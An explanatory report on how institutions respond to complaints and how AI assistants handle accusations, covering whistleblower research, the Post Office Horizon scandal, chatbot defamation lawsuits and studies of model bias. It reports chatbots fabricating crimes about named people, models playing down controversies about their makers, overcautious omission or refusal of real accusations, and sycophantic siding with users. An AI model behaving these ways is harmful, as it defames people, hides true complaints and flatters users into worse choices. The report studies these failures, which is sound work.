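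Outside reviews give a rough idea of how often police forces mishandle complaints. In 2024/25, the IOPC completed 2,015 valid reviews and found that the force's handling or decision was not "reasonable and proportionate" in 601 of them, or 30%. IOPC (2025) presented the same result as forces having acted appropriately in 70% of reviews. Most formal cases don't lead to a review request, though. Forces finished 31,687 that year, while the IOPC received 2,428 applications and local policing bodies received another 4,247. Applications to the IOPC rose by about a quarter the following year (IOPC, 2026). A successful review also doesn't prove the original allegation, because it may show only that the force explained its decision badly.

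A complaint published in the news may be more likely to be true than an average one, because reporters prefer accusations that come with documents and a newspaper's lawyers may remove claims it couldn't defend in court. But famous complaints are often famous because the complainant won, so anyone who judged the reliability of whistleblowers by those cases would greatly overestimate it.

### How institutions treat people who complain

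Beri and Baker faced this problem when they studied what happens to whistleblowers. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020, and researched most cases for between 90 minutes and three hours each. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, depending on whether unclear cases are counted as retaliation.

Harassment was the most common form of retaliation, affecting 27% to 37% of the 30 whistleblowers, followed by unjust dismissal at 20% to 30%. At least four received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43% to 57% and helped those of 17% to 30%.

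The sample is small and mostly American, and Beri and Baker point out that it contains only well-known cases in which the whistleblower succeeded. Retaliation may be rarer in small disputes that an employer resolves quietly, and more common among people who never became well known because their employers silenced them early.

This limits what we can infer from retaliation about a particular complaint. Suppose the hospital suspends the nurse. We could treat the suspension as evidence that she is right only if we knew how often hospitals suspend people whose accusations are false, and we can't learn that from a sample of successful whistleblowers. An employer might be as likely to punish a false accuser out of anger as a truthful one out of fear.

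At least a third of the whistleblowers in the sample seemed to have a grudge, and at least 87% seemed to have a moral reason, so some seemed to have both. All of the cases came from lists of people whose reports had succeeded. So evidence that the nurse dislikes her manager would also be a poor reason to dismiss her photographs.

Retaliation can also destroy the evidence that would settle a complaint. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Woodlock, Olejníková and colleagues, 2026) examined six prosecuted cases of serial child sexual abuse by childcare workers. One offender, Shannon McCoole, worked in South Australian childcare and later in state-run residential care. A psychological screening had rated him "very unsuitable" for work with children. When a female colleague raised concerns about him, managers made him her supervisor and described her and other women as "a bunch of scorned old women". She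 reported 18 incidents of intimidation.

Police caught McCoole in 2014 through a separate investigation of online abuse material. Until then, an official file would have shown a promoted employee and some unsupported complaints. The researchers chose only cases with a convicted offender, so their work can't show how often such warnings are correct, but it does show how a true warning can look unfounded in the official record.

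*A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) models mathematically how this might happen in Britain's National Health Service. In the model, a whistleblower reports a problem, colleagues decide whether to back the report, and managers look at how many did. Backing it can be risky even for a colleague who believes it, because witnesses have to explain their own conduct. If other nurses signed the altered rotas, for example, they would incriminate themselves by supporting the nurse. Most colleagues stay silent unless the problem is very serious, and managers take their silence as a sign that the report is weak.

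The report is then filed as "unsubstantiated", with no record of why. A new manager who reads the file becomes a little more skeptical of the next report, and this skepticism can grow through several managers, though each acts reasonably on the record. Laws that protect the whistleblower don't solve the problem, because they don't reduce the risk to her colleagues. Ercole proposes an amnesty for witnesses, similar to the leniency that competition authorities offer to cartel members who confess. The model rests on assumptions about what each person gains and loses, so it shows how true reports could fail, but not how often they do.

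Psychologists who study the harm such responses cause call it *institutional betrayal*. The term covers harm that an institution does to people who depend on it, including by how it responds to their reports. Carly Smith and Jennifer Freyd surveyed 345 female college students for "Dangerous Safe Havens" (2013). About 45% of those who had unwanted sexual experiences also reported institutional betrayal, such as a university making the experience difficult to report. These women had more anxiety and dissociation than women who reported no betrayal.

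Smidt, Adams-Clark and Freyd (2023), in *Institutional courage buffers against institutional betrayal, protects employee health*, found something similar in workplaces. They surveyed 805 full-time American employees online, of whom 317 had experienced sexual harassment. Nearly 55% of the 317 reported at least one of 12 kinds of betrayal, such as the employer covering up the harassment or punishing them for reporting it. But 76% reported at least one supportive response, so at least about three in ten must have reported both. An employer can apparently investigate a complaint properly and also punish the person who made it.

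Both surveys relied on people's own accounts and counted a single "yes" as betrayal. They also measured betrayal and distress at the same time, so distress may have made some people judge their institution more harshly. Dufour (2024), in *The Insidiousness of Institutional Betrayal*, reviewed 100 articles about sexual violence on campus and found that most studies using the standard questionnaire had altered it. The articles applied the term "institutional betrayal" to everything from a staff member ignoring a report to government policy, which makes their percentages hard to compare. Dufour did all the screening and coding alone, which is a weakness of the review. None of this research tested whether institutions' denials were false.

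Freyd also named a pattern of response DARVO ("deny, attack, and reverse victim and offender"), in which the accused denies the act, attacks the accuser's credibility and claims to be the real victim. A hospital would be doing this if it called the nurse unstable and said she had endangered patients by frightening them.

Sarah Harsey and Freyd tested whether the tactic works on observers. In an experiment published in 2020, 316 university students read about a violent relationship. Those who read a version in which the perpetrator used DARVO found the victim less believable and more responsible for the violence. In a second experiment with 360 students, those who had first learned about DARVO found the perpetrator less believable and the victim more believable.

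Harsey and Freyd ran a similar study in 2023 with 230 students and a fictional sexual assault. DARVO again made the perpetrator seem less abusive and the victim more abusive. These effects were among the largest and accounted for about 9% of the variation in the ratings. The effect on the perpetrator's believability was smaller, at about 3%.

All the readers were students judging fictional individuals, so a statement from a hospital's press office might affect people differently. The experiments also told readers, in effect, who was guilty. In a real dispute, an innocent person will also deny the accusation, question the accuser's honesty and feel like a victim. DARVO is therefore poor evidence of guilt, and teaching people (or models) to distrust anyone who responds this way could harm the falsely accused. The more useful lesson is that an attack on the nurse's character shouldn't reduce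 anyone's confidence in her photographs unless it gives a reason to think she faked them.

### The Post Office Horizon scandal

For nearly twenty years, the British Post Office insisted that its accounting system, Horizon, was reliable, while the people who used it said it showed debts that didn't exist. The state-owned company began installing the Fujitsu system in 1999. Self-employed *subpostmasters* ran most of its branches, and the Post Office held them responsible when Horizon showed money missing. Many reported shortfalls they couldn't explain, and staff told some of them that nobody else had the problem.

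By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data, over 700 of them in prosecutions the Post Office brought itself. Others lost their savings repaying money that had never gone missing. Wyn Williams, the retired judge who led the public inquiry, reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result.

The Post Office had some basis for its confidence. Horizon processed millions of transactions a day, nearly all of them correctly, and some subpostmasters did steal. But a system's general accuracy is a poor guide to disputed cases. Suppose a fault created a false shortfall at one branch in a thousand each year. The Post Office had about 12,000 branches in 2010, so 12 innocent subpostmasters a year would face an unexplained debt, and most would presumably complain. Horizon could therefore be wrong in many of the disputes even if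 it was right at 99.9% of branches.

In August 2010, Rod Ismay, a senior manager at the Post Office, wrote an internal review defending its Horizon system. He later told the public inquiry that he had been asked for reasons to be confident in Horizon, not reasons to doubt it. A review with those instructions would have defended Horizon whether or not it worked, so its conclusion has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Ismay also warned against an independent review, partly because the Post Office would have to disclose it in court and people might conclude that the Post Office doubted Horizon.

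The convictions weren't independent of the Post Office's account, though they looked like stronger evidence than its denials. Prosecutors relied on Horizon's own figures, and English courts presumed a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. The subpostmasters couldn't easily produce any, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical records. Somebody who asked in 2011 whether Horizon was faulty would have found hundreds of guilty verdicts and pleas, and only a small number of press reports on the other side, such as a 2009 investigation by *Computer Weekly*.

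Some defendants pleaded guilty to avoid a worse charge. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, admitted false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a theft charge. The Post Office's own investigator had written that he could find no evidence of theft.

In 2012, the Post Office hired outside forensic accountants, Second Sight. In an interim report in July 2013, the firm said it had so far found no system-wide problems with the software, but it also described two defects that had affected 76 branches. The Post Office emphasized the first finding, and it ended the firm's work in 2015, after later reports had become more critical.

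A lawsuit by 555 claimants, mostly subpostmasters, produced the decisive evidence by forcing the Post Office to disclose technical records and letting both sides question expert witnesses. In December 2019, the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls many times. He described the Post Office's approach as "bare assertions and denials that ignore what has actually occurred". The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament cancelled hundreds more in 2024.

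The Horizon case shows how one unreliable source can look like several independent ones. The Post Office's statements, the internal review and the convictions all depended on the same computer system, and an assistant that counted them as separate sources would have become more confident with each one. The case can't show how often official denials are false, since people remember it because the institution was wrong.

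In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker defines *testimonial injustice* as giving a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. Her best-known example is Tom Robinson, the black defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whom a white jury refuses to believe. The managers' dismissal of McCoole's colleagues as "scorned old women" fits the definition well.

The subpostmasters' case fits Fricker's account of testimonial injustice less neatly. In 2023, the Post Office apologized for an old document with instructions for investigators to classify suspects by offensive racial categories, so prejudice may have played a part in some cases. But the Post Office disbelieved people of many backgrounds, apparently in large part because it trusted the computer. Fricker generally doesn't count excessive trust in one speaker as a testimonial injustice to another. José Medina objected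 in 2011 that credibility is comparative, so giving one side too much can mean giving the other too little. On his view, an assistant that treats a hospital's denial as a finding could wrong the nurse even if it has no prejudice against nurses.

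## Caution about unverified allegations

An assistant that called the subpostmasters' complaints about Horizon "unverified" in 2011 would have been correct. But that may not have justified playing the complaints down, because the Post Office itself was a large part of the reason nobody had verified them.

The habit works roughly like this. An assistant comes across an accusation against a named person or organization, and its training has given it some sense of whether anyone has verified it. If nobody seems to have, the assistant can respond in several ways. When a patient asks about the nurse's hospital, it might:

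- hedge, by mentioning "unconfirmed allegations" about staffing records
- omit the accusation and describe the hospital's size and specialties
- refuse to discuss allegations against named parties
- redirect the patient to an official source

If the assistant hedges, the patient at least learns that the accusation exists. A patient who isn't told about it has no reason to ask further. Referring the patient to a regulator's inspection reports could be useful, but referring them to the hospital's complaints office sends them to the organization the nurse is accusing.

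Hedging seems to track the evidence only weakly, which makes it harder to defend. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers. As a way of telling wrong answers from right ones, hedging scored 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These questions had known answers and weren't accusations, and "alleged" means something more specific than "probably". Still, the result gives little reason to assume that assistants save their caution for the weakest accusations.

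### What counts as verified

Most people accept a criminal conviction, a regulator's finding, an internal review or a report in a major newspaper as some verification, and an assistant trained on people's writing and judgments probably does too. But an accused institution can influence all of these, often without doing anything improper. It decides who carries out an internal review, what the reviewer may look at and whether anyone else sees the result. Newspapers usually want documents before they print an accusation, and the institution holds them. Its lawyers can write to the editor. Criminal courts convict individuals far more often than organizations, and a prosecution can take years.

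Regulators often settle before anyone decides whether an accusation is true. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, describes one such case. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused Sergii Grybniak and his company of selling unregistered crypto tokens and misleading investors. A court ruled against him on registration but found that the facts about fraud were in dispute. He then accepted a judgment with a $100,000 penalty, without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court decided whether he had committed fraud. A hospital that settles on similar terms can accurately continue to call the accusation unproven.

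Institutions can also produce verification for their own accusations. Suppose the hospital accuses the nurse of breaching confidentiality by photographing the rotas. It can hold a disciplinary hearing, rule against her and dismiss her, and an assistant can then accurately report that an investigation found misconduct. She can't hold a hearing about the hospital. She can go to a regulator or an employment tribunal, where some complainants win, but until the case ends, an assistant that applied one rule to everybody would still describe the hospital's accusation as a finding and hers as an allegation.

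### Crimes that models invented

The best argument for caution is that assistants have accused innocent people of terrible things. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, asked ChatGPT about himself, its answer described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons. The answer also included correct details, such as his home town and the number and sex of his children, which would have made the accusation more believable to a neighbor. Holmen was a private person with no public record to contradict the accusation. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority.

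Brian Hood's case shows that caution can also protect whistleblowers. Hood had worked for Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank, and told the authorities about bribes paid to foreign officials for banknote-printing contracts. Prosecutors never charged him. By 2023 he was a mayor in Victoria, and members of the public told him that ChatGPT was describing him as one of the guilty parties. In April, Reuters reported that his lawyers had given OpenAI 28 days to correct the error. He never sued. An assistant that refused to call a named person a criminal without a record of a conviction would have protected him.

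In 2024, Microsoft's Copilot made a similar error about Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, describing him as the perpetrator of crimes of the kind he had covered, including child abuse. Both men's names appeared near descriptions of crimes because they had reported them, one to the authorities and the other in newspapers. A model that learns which words occur together could easily confuse the person who reported a crime with the person who committed it. If that explanation is right, complainants are more exposed to this error than most people, and an assistant might describe the nurse as the one who falsified the records.

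People who share a name with somebody else face a related risk. *Wrong with Confidence* includes questions that did not specify which person or thing they were about. Only 27 of the model's 471 attempted answers included a stated assumption or a mention of the missing context, and 52.0% of the attempts were wrong.

OpenAI apparently addressed Hood's problem with a crude filter. In December 2024, Ars Technica reported that ChatGPT broke off its answer whenever it was about to produce certain names, including his. The filter also blocked the name of Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment, citing a newspaper article that didn't exist. Users had noticed the filter through the name "David Mayer", which OpenAI soon unblocked, saying one of its tools had flagged it by mistake. The filter stopped ChatGPT from calling Hood a criminal, but it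 also stopped ChatGPT from naming him as the person who exposed the bribery, and it affected everyone else who shared a blocked name.

In nearly all of these errors, the model made up the accusation, and nobody had previously accused Holmen of murder. The nurse has actually made her accusation, and she has photographs. Caution about inventing accusations doesn't harm her and may protect her, but caution about repeating accusations that somebody has made can hurt her. An assistant can distinguish the two fairly well when it has retrieved a source, because it can check that the accusation is there. It often can't when it answers from memory, which gives a developer a reason to train caution about both.

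How much caution a real accusation deserves depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the accusation is true, *F* the harm of repeating it if it is false, and *S* the harm of staying silent if it is true. Repeating it does less harm on average when

p > F ÷ (F + S)

If repeating a false accusation is four times as harmful as suppressing a true one, an assistant should repeat an accusation only if it is at least 80% likely to be true. If suppressing a true accusation is three times as harmful as repeating a false one, perhaps because patients are in danger, 25% is enough. An accusation against the ward manager needs a high threshold because she could lose her career. The threshold for the hospital could be lower, since it can publish a rebuttal and will probably survive a false report. An assistant can also report that two sets of records differ without accusing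 anyone of forgery.

### What the courts have decided

Defamation law gives developers a reason to prefer silence. A person whom an assistant falsely calls a criminal can sue the developer, but the nurse can't sue because an assistant left her out. Summarizing an accusation is also riskier than linking to it. In the United States, Section 230 shields websites from most claims over what their users write, so a search engine can safely list the nurse's forum post. But an assistant's developer supplies the wording of its answers, and according to *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a Hoover Institution conversation with the law professor Eugene Volokh, Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content.

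Munich Regional Court I (2026) drew a similar line on May 28, 2026, when it barred Google from repeating false claims in its AI Overviews about two publishing companies, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The summaries had confused the publishers with companies that were actually shady (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's reasons: the summaries used their own wording, they contained claims found in no source, and treating them like search results would leave victims without a remedy. Google said it would appeal.

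In the best-known American case, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit about gun rights, and after several failed attempts it produced a fictitious one in which Walters was accused of embezzling money. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds, according to *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026): a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no damages to recover. The journalist had seen repeated warnings about errors and worked out that the story was false, so the ruling may offer developers little protection when somebody believes the output.

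Robby Starbuck, an American activist against corporate diversity programs, has got further. He sued Meta because its chatbot had falsely placed him at the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. According to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*, Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him as an adviser on political bias, and he is seeking $15 million from Google in a separate suit. The Google suit lists 22 statements from August to October 2025, including accusations of rape, a shooting and abuse of an ex-wife who doesn't exist.

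On July 24, 2026, the Delaware judge in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026), refused to dismiss any part of the lawsuit. Adams had to assume at this stage that Starbuck's factual claims were true, so the ruling is not a finding against Google. For example, Starbuck says that false statements about him reached 2,843,917 users, but he got that figure from Google's own AI. Adams accepted only that the figure might be right, and left the effect of Google's disclaimers to be decided later.

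Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, may have a stronger case because it can point to lost business. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* describes customers who canceled after seeing a false claim in Google search results that the state's attorney general had sued the company. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports that one canceled contract was worth $150,000 and that the company estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it.

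The lawsuits that Grybniak has since filed against Google and X are closer to the nurse's situation, because somebody really had accused him. He sued because, he says, their AI tools reported that a court had ruled he committed fraud. The word "alleged" would have been accurate, since the SEC alleged fraud and he settled without admitting it.

No US court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot as of late 2025, and the rulings against Google since then are preliminary. *When ChatGPT Lies* (Pope and Levine-Patton, 2026) advises prospective plaintiffs to show real harm, repeated errors and a developer that ignored warnings. James Keene's lawsuit follows this pattern. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that Google privately apologized for calling him a murderer serving a life sentence, then kept publishing false claims about him until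 late September 2026. A judge let part of the case proceed that month, and Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14.

If ignoring a warning makes a developer easier to sue, a lawyer's letter gives the developer a good reason to act, and blocking a name is easier than finding out who is right. Institutions have lawyers to write such letters. They could plausibly use them to remove true accusations from an assistant, though none seems to have been caught doing so. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, expects answer engines to become more cautious and stop naming ambiguous businesses, but this is a search marketer's prediction, not a measurement.

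### Who can afford to sue

Grybniak's two lawsuits were the eighth and ninth of their kind in US courts by The Volokh Conspiracy's count, a small number for products with hundreds of millions of users. The American plaintiffs described above are a radio host, an activist, a television producer, a man who settled with a regulator and a solar contractor. None is a hospital, a university or a large employer. Developers may therefore be cautious mainly because their models have generated false claims about individuals and small businesses. The court record so far offers little support for the idea that developers fear powerful institutions.

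Complainants have more to fear from such institutions than developers do. A *SLAPP* ("strategic lawsuit against public participation") is a suit meant to silence a critic through cost and worry, so the plaintiff can lose in court and still get what it wanted. A suit with some merit can also be very unequal. McDonald's sued two London activists, Helen Steel and David Morris, over a critical leaflet. Libel defendants couldn't get legal aid, so the two largely defended themselves in one of the longest trials in English history. The judge ruled in 1997 that some of the leaflet's claims were true and others were libelous. In 2005, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the lack of legal aid had made the trial unfair.

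Most US states now have laws against SLAPPs. Typically, the defendant can ask for an early dismissal, other work on the case stops, and the plaintiff has to show that the claim has some merit. A plaintiff who can't may have to pay the defendant's legal fees. There is no federal equivalent. A 2024 European Union directive requires protections in cross-border cases, and a 2023 British law covers only speech about economic crime. These laws matter to assistants mainly because they make the nurse less likely to delete a post out of fear of a lawsuit, so a search can still find it.

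Defamation law protects individuals more than institutions in some respects. Government bodies can't sue for libel in the United States or England, although individual officials can. English law also requires a company to show serious financial loss. In the United States, public figures have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, while private people generally have to prove only negligence. The law therefore gives a developer more reason to be careful about a ward manager than about a health ministry. But a nurse who takes her accusation to the press may become a public figure in that dispute, and she would then have to prove actual malice if she sued over an assistant's false statement about her.

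### How reporters and Wikipedia editors handle accusations

Reporters start by attributing a claim to its source, as in "the nurse alleges". Attribution isn't a complete legal defense, because American and English courts generally treat repeating a libel like making it. Fair and accurate reports of official proceedings are an important exception. A newspaper can therefore report an accusation made in a lawsuit more safely than the same accusation made in a forum post, so complainants who can afford to sue also gain some publicity.

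Some American courts have also accepted a *neutral reportage* defense. It comes from a 1977 appeals court decision about a *New York Times* article, which reported that the National Audubon Society had accused scientists who defended the pesticide DDT of being "paid to lie". The court held that a newspaper may accurately and neutrally report serious charges by "a responsible, prominent organization" against a public figure, even if the reporter doubts them. That case involved an institution's accusation against individuals. The nurse isn't a prominent organization, so on the court's wording, the defense wouldn't cover a report of her accusation. Several other American courts have rejected the defense altogether. The English version, now in the Defamation Act 2013, protects an accurate and impartial account of a dispute on a matter of public interest and doesn't require a prominent accuser.

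Reporters also look for corroboration, such as a second witness or a document, and they put the accusation to the accused before publishing. This last practice, the *right of reply*, can also produce evidence. A reporter who asks which agency supplied the two missing nurses may get an answer that somebody can check, or a revealing refusal. An assistant can usually draw only on replies that already exist. The hospital has usually published one, but a nurse it accuses may have none online.

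Wikipedia's editors can't phone anyone for comment either, so their rules are a closer model for assistants. If several reliable, independent sources document a relevant allegation against a public figure, it belongs in the article even if the subject dislikes it. Editors have to call it an allegation and include any denial. If the person isn't a public figure, editors must seriously consider leaving out an accusation of crime unless a court has convicted that person. These rules cover living people, while companies and other organizations normally fall under Wikipedia's ordinary sourcing rules.

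Under this approach, an assistant would leave the ward manager's name out of an answer about the rotas but could include a well-documented accusation against the hospital. The nurse would still depend on newspapers to report her complaint, because Wikipedia requires published sources and her photographs alone wouldn't qualify, however clear they were.

### Whether assistants hedge more for institutions

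No published study appears to have tested whether assistants hedge more when an individual accuses an institution than when an institution accuses an individual.

*Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that made them. A second model graded each answer on whether its language made the company look better or worse than the facts in the prompt did, and on whether it left out relevant negative information. The comparison shows that a system can treat companies differently from one another, but it doesn't cover disputes between a company and an individual, and a system that protects its maker might still be willing to criticize a hospital.

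*Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (2025) asked models about the human rights of different groups. Some models hedged on as many as 6 of the 23 questions about a group, but that is too few questions to establish bias against any particular group.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) measured how often models left accusations and praise out of their descriptions of political figures, and some of its results go against the idea that models shield the powerful. In one set of Spanish-language answers about American figures, the nine models omitted accusations 2.7% to 20.3% of the time and praise 5.0% to 26.7% of the time, and every model omitted praise more often than accusations. Politicians are unusual, however, because newspapers have already printed most of the accusations against them many times, so a cautious assistant would have little reason to leave those accusations out.

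## How assistants judge disputes between unequal parties

People ask assistants not only to report accusations but also to decide who is right. A bystander may paste in two accounts of a quarrel and ask who is at fault, or a manager may ask whether an employee's complaint about him is fair. Researchers have tested requests like these by changing one fact about the parties, such as their jobs or which of them is the user, and checking whether the verdict changes. Few of the test disputes involve an institution, but many involve people of unequal standing.

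### Surgeons, painters and professors

The simplest theory is that assistants favor the party with more authority. If so, a prestigious job would help its holder in every dispute, and a document would help whoever had it by about the same amount. *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (Lee, 2026) tested this theory in August 2026 on six models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model answered each version of an invented dispute 200 times.

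In one dispute, two people have the same eye injury and each blames the other. When Lee didn't mention their jobs, no model ever blamed one person more than the other. Lee then described one as a surgeon and the other as a painter.

| Model | Blamed the surgeon more | Blamed the painter more | Blamed neither more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1 | 2 | 197 |
| Gemini | 0 | 146 | 54 |
| GPT | 0 | 0 | 200 |
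| Grok | 1 | 193 | 6 |
| Llama | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Qwen | 9 | 171 | 20 |

Of the 523 unequal verdicts, 512 went against the painter. This may reflect deference to the surgeon, but according to Lee, the jobs may also have suggested how the accident happened. A painter might swing a brush carelessly, while a surgeon has steady hands. Comparing a surgeon with an accountant would have tested the effect of prestige more cleanly. The jobs had little or no effect on the verdicts of three models, so models don't always use the parties' jobs to assign blame.

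In another dispute, about a dog and a cat, most of the models mainly blamed the dog's owner when they knew nothing about either person. Lee then made the dog's owner a prosecutor and the other party a police officer. Claude and Grok still blamed the dog's owner almost every time, but the number of runs in which Llama did so fell from 128 to 7, and it mostly blamed the police officer instead. Llama's shift is hard to explain if prestige simply adds weight to each side, because the two jobs should then have roughly canceled out.

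The third dispute is the closest to a complaint. A student and a professor each say that the other struck first. One has a bruised face and an official medical report, and the other claims a broken foot but has no documents. Lee gave the bruise and the report to the student in one version and to the professor in the other, then recorded whom the model's advice was meant to protect. The table shows how often that was only one of them. In nearly all the other runs, it was both.

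| Model | Student has the report: only student protected | Student has the report: only professor protected | Professor has the report: only student protected | Professor has the report: only professor protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 61 | 0 | 2 | 95 |
| Gemini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT | 130 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Grok | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama | 50 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Qwen | 144 | 1 | 2 | 44 |

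The report clearly helped the student in four models, but it helped the professor in only two. GPT protected the student alone in 130 runs when the student had the report, and the professor alone in 3 runs when the professor had it. Claude, by contrast, protected the professor alone more often than the student alone. Together, the six models protected only the person with the report 387 times when that person was the student and 142 times when it was the professor.

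These numbers are hard to reconcile with a rule that authority wins, and Claude's results contradict a rule that the weaker party wins. How much a document helps its holder seems to depend on who the holder is, and models differ in which party benefits more. A nurse with photographs might do better or worse than her hospital would with evidence of the same quality, depending on the assistant.

Extra protection for a student isn't necessarily a bias, because a professor usually has power over the student's grades and career. A sensible adviser might worry more about the student even if it didn't know who struck first. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the report and the bruise, because the two always appeared together.

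The parties' identities can even determine whether a model stays neutral. In another of Lee's scenarios, two injured people need the only sleeping bag left after a disaster. Claude declined to choose between them in 39 of 200 runs. When one of them had a medical report, it declined in 194. When the person with the report was a surgeon and the other was a nurse, it declined in 44. Grok declined in 0, 85 and 0 runs of the same three versions. A user who gets a noncommittal answer would probably assume the evidence was too thin for a verdict, but the model might have given one on the same evidence if the parties had had different jobs.

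Lee worked alone and classified all the answers by hand, although an automated check agreed with every label. The cases are short, artificial and in English, and none has an employer or a hospital as a party. Results like these also may not last, since one pattern that Llama showed had appeared earlier in Claude Sonnet 4.6 but was gone from the newer Claude model.

Status had a small but more consistent effect when models played the parties. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had models act out conversations between pairs such as a manager and an employee, with one trying to change the other's mind. In all six models, the higher-status character succeeded more often, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points. With GPT-5, the higher-status character succeeded 18.2% of the time and the lower-status character 15.7%.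 A model playing an employee may yield to a manager because employees often do, so these results are weak evidence about how an assistant would judge a dispute between them.

### When nobody knows what happened

Many complaints begin as a suspicion. A worker notices that a supervisor has turned cold and wonders whether it means anything. For *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 questions about ambiguous situations like this one, covering dating, friendship, teachers and students, and workplace hierarchies. In March 2025, they put each question to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash and collected 72 answers.

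Only 9 of the 72 answers left the matter open. Many of the others used words such as "maybe" and "possibly" but still led the reader to one explanation. Advice often favored one explanation too. All 18 workplace answers recommended an action that made sense only if a particular explanation was true.

Assistants may not be neutral by default in every kind of dispute. An assistant that calls a public dispute "unresolved" may decide who is right in a private one from a few sentences of description. Public disputes involve named parties, and training gives models more reason to be cautious about those. A supervisor in a user's question is usually anonymous, and so can't sue over the answer.

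Half of the questions were in the first person ("My supervisor has been unusually cold") and half described a comparable situation in the third person ("A student says their teacher has become unusually distant"). In the teacher–student cases, the models developed the narrator's interpretation in 4 of 9 first-person answers and 0 of 9 third-person ones. If this pattern is real, a student who asks about a teacher may be more likely to get a sympathetic reading than a parent or friend who asks on the student's behalf.

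This contrast may well not be real. If the narrator made no difference, all four of those answers would still fall in the same group about 8% of the time. Yuan and colleagues also picked out this contrast as the largest of several, and the nine answers in each group came from only three questions. They write that their dataset is too small to show that models systematically side with authority. One researcher did all the coding, and the models they tested are several generations old.

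Their general point doesn't depend on that contrast. An interpretation can sound neutral and still give one party more benefit of the doubt. Telling a student that a teacher is probably just busy may be kind, and the explanation may be right, but it is also the one the teacher would prefer.

### When one of the parties is the user

The user's own stake in a dispute seems to affect an assistant's judgment much more than anyone's job does. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, measured this effect with 60 disputes about matters such as inheritance, shared housing and conflicts at work. Each prompt gave both parties' full accounts, one labeled "my side" and the other "their side", and the model had to say whom it would side with, answering only "You" or "Them". The researchers then swapped the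 labels without changing the accounts.

They measured the change in log-odds. If *p* is the probability that the model sides with party A, the log-odds are

ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

and the effect of the label is

log-odds when A is the user − log-odds when B is the user

A model that judged only the content would score zero. GPT-4.1 averaged 9.34, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, averaged 16.10. If a model has no preference in a dispute apart from the label, a score of 9.34 means that it sides with A about 99% of the time when A is the user and about 1% of the time when B is.

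The averages hide some variety. Qwen favored the user in all 60 disputes, but GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of them.

Asking for fairness didn't reliably produce it. When Christian and Mazor added an instruction not to be "sycophantic or biased in my favor just because I'm the one asking", GPT-4.1's average went from 9.34 to −5.94, replacing a bias towards the user with a smaller bias against them. In a dispute where the model otherwise had no preference, the user's side would now win only about 5% of the time. Qwen continued to favor the user strongly whatever the instruction. Concealing which side was the user's worked better than any of the instructions.

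A nurse who wants an honest opinion might well tell the assistant not to flatter her, and with a model like GPT-4.1, that instruction could tilt the answer towards her hospital. Both models are old, though, and a one-word answer can't express a mixed verdict.

People usually give an assistant only their own side of the story. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in this situation. Across requests for personal advice, the models approved of the user's behavior 49% more often than people did. The study also used 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they were in the wrong in a conflict and other readers judged that they were. The models still approved of the poster's behavior in 51% of these cases on average.

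Such approval changes what people intend to do. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that pushed back. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments with imagined conflicts. Participants rated the sycophantic answers as better and trusted them more.

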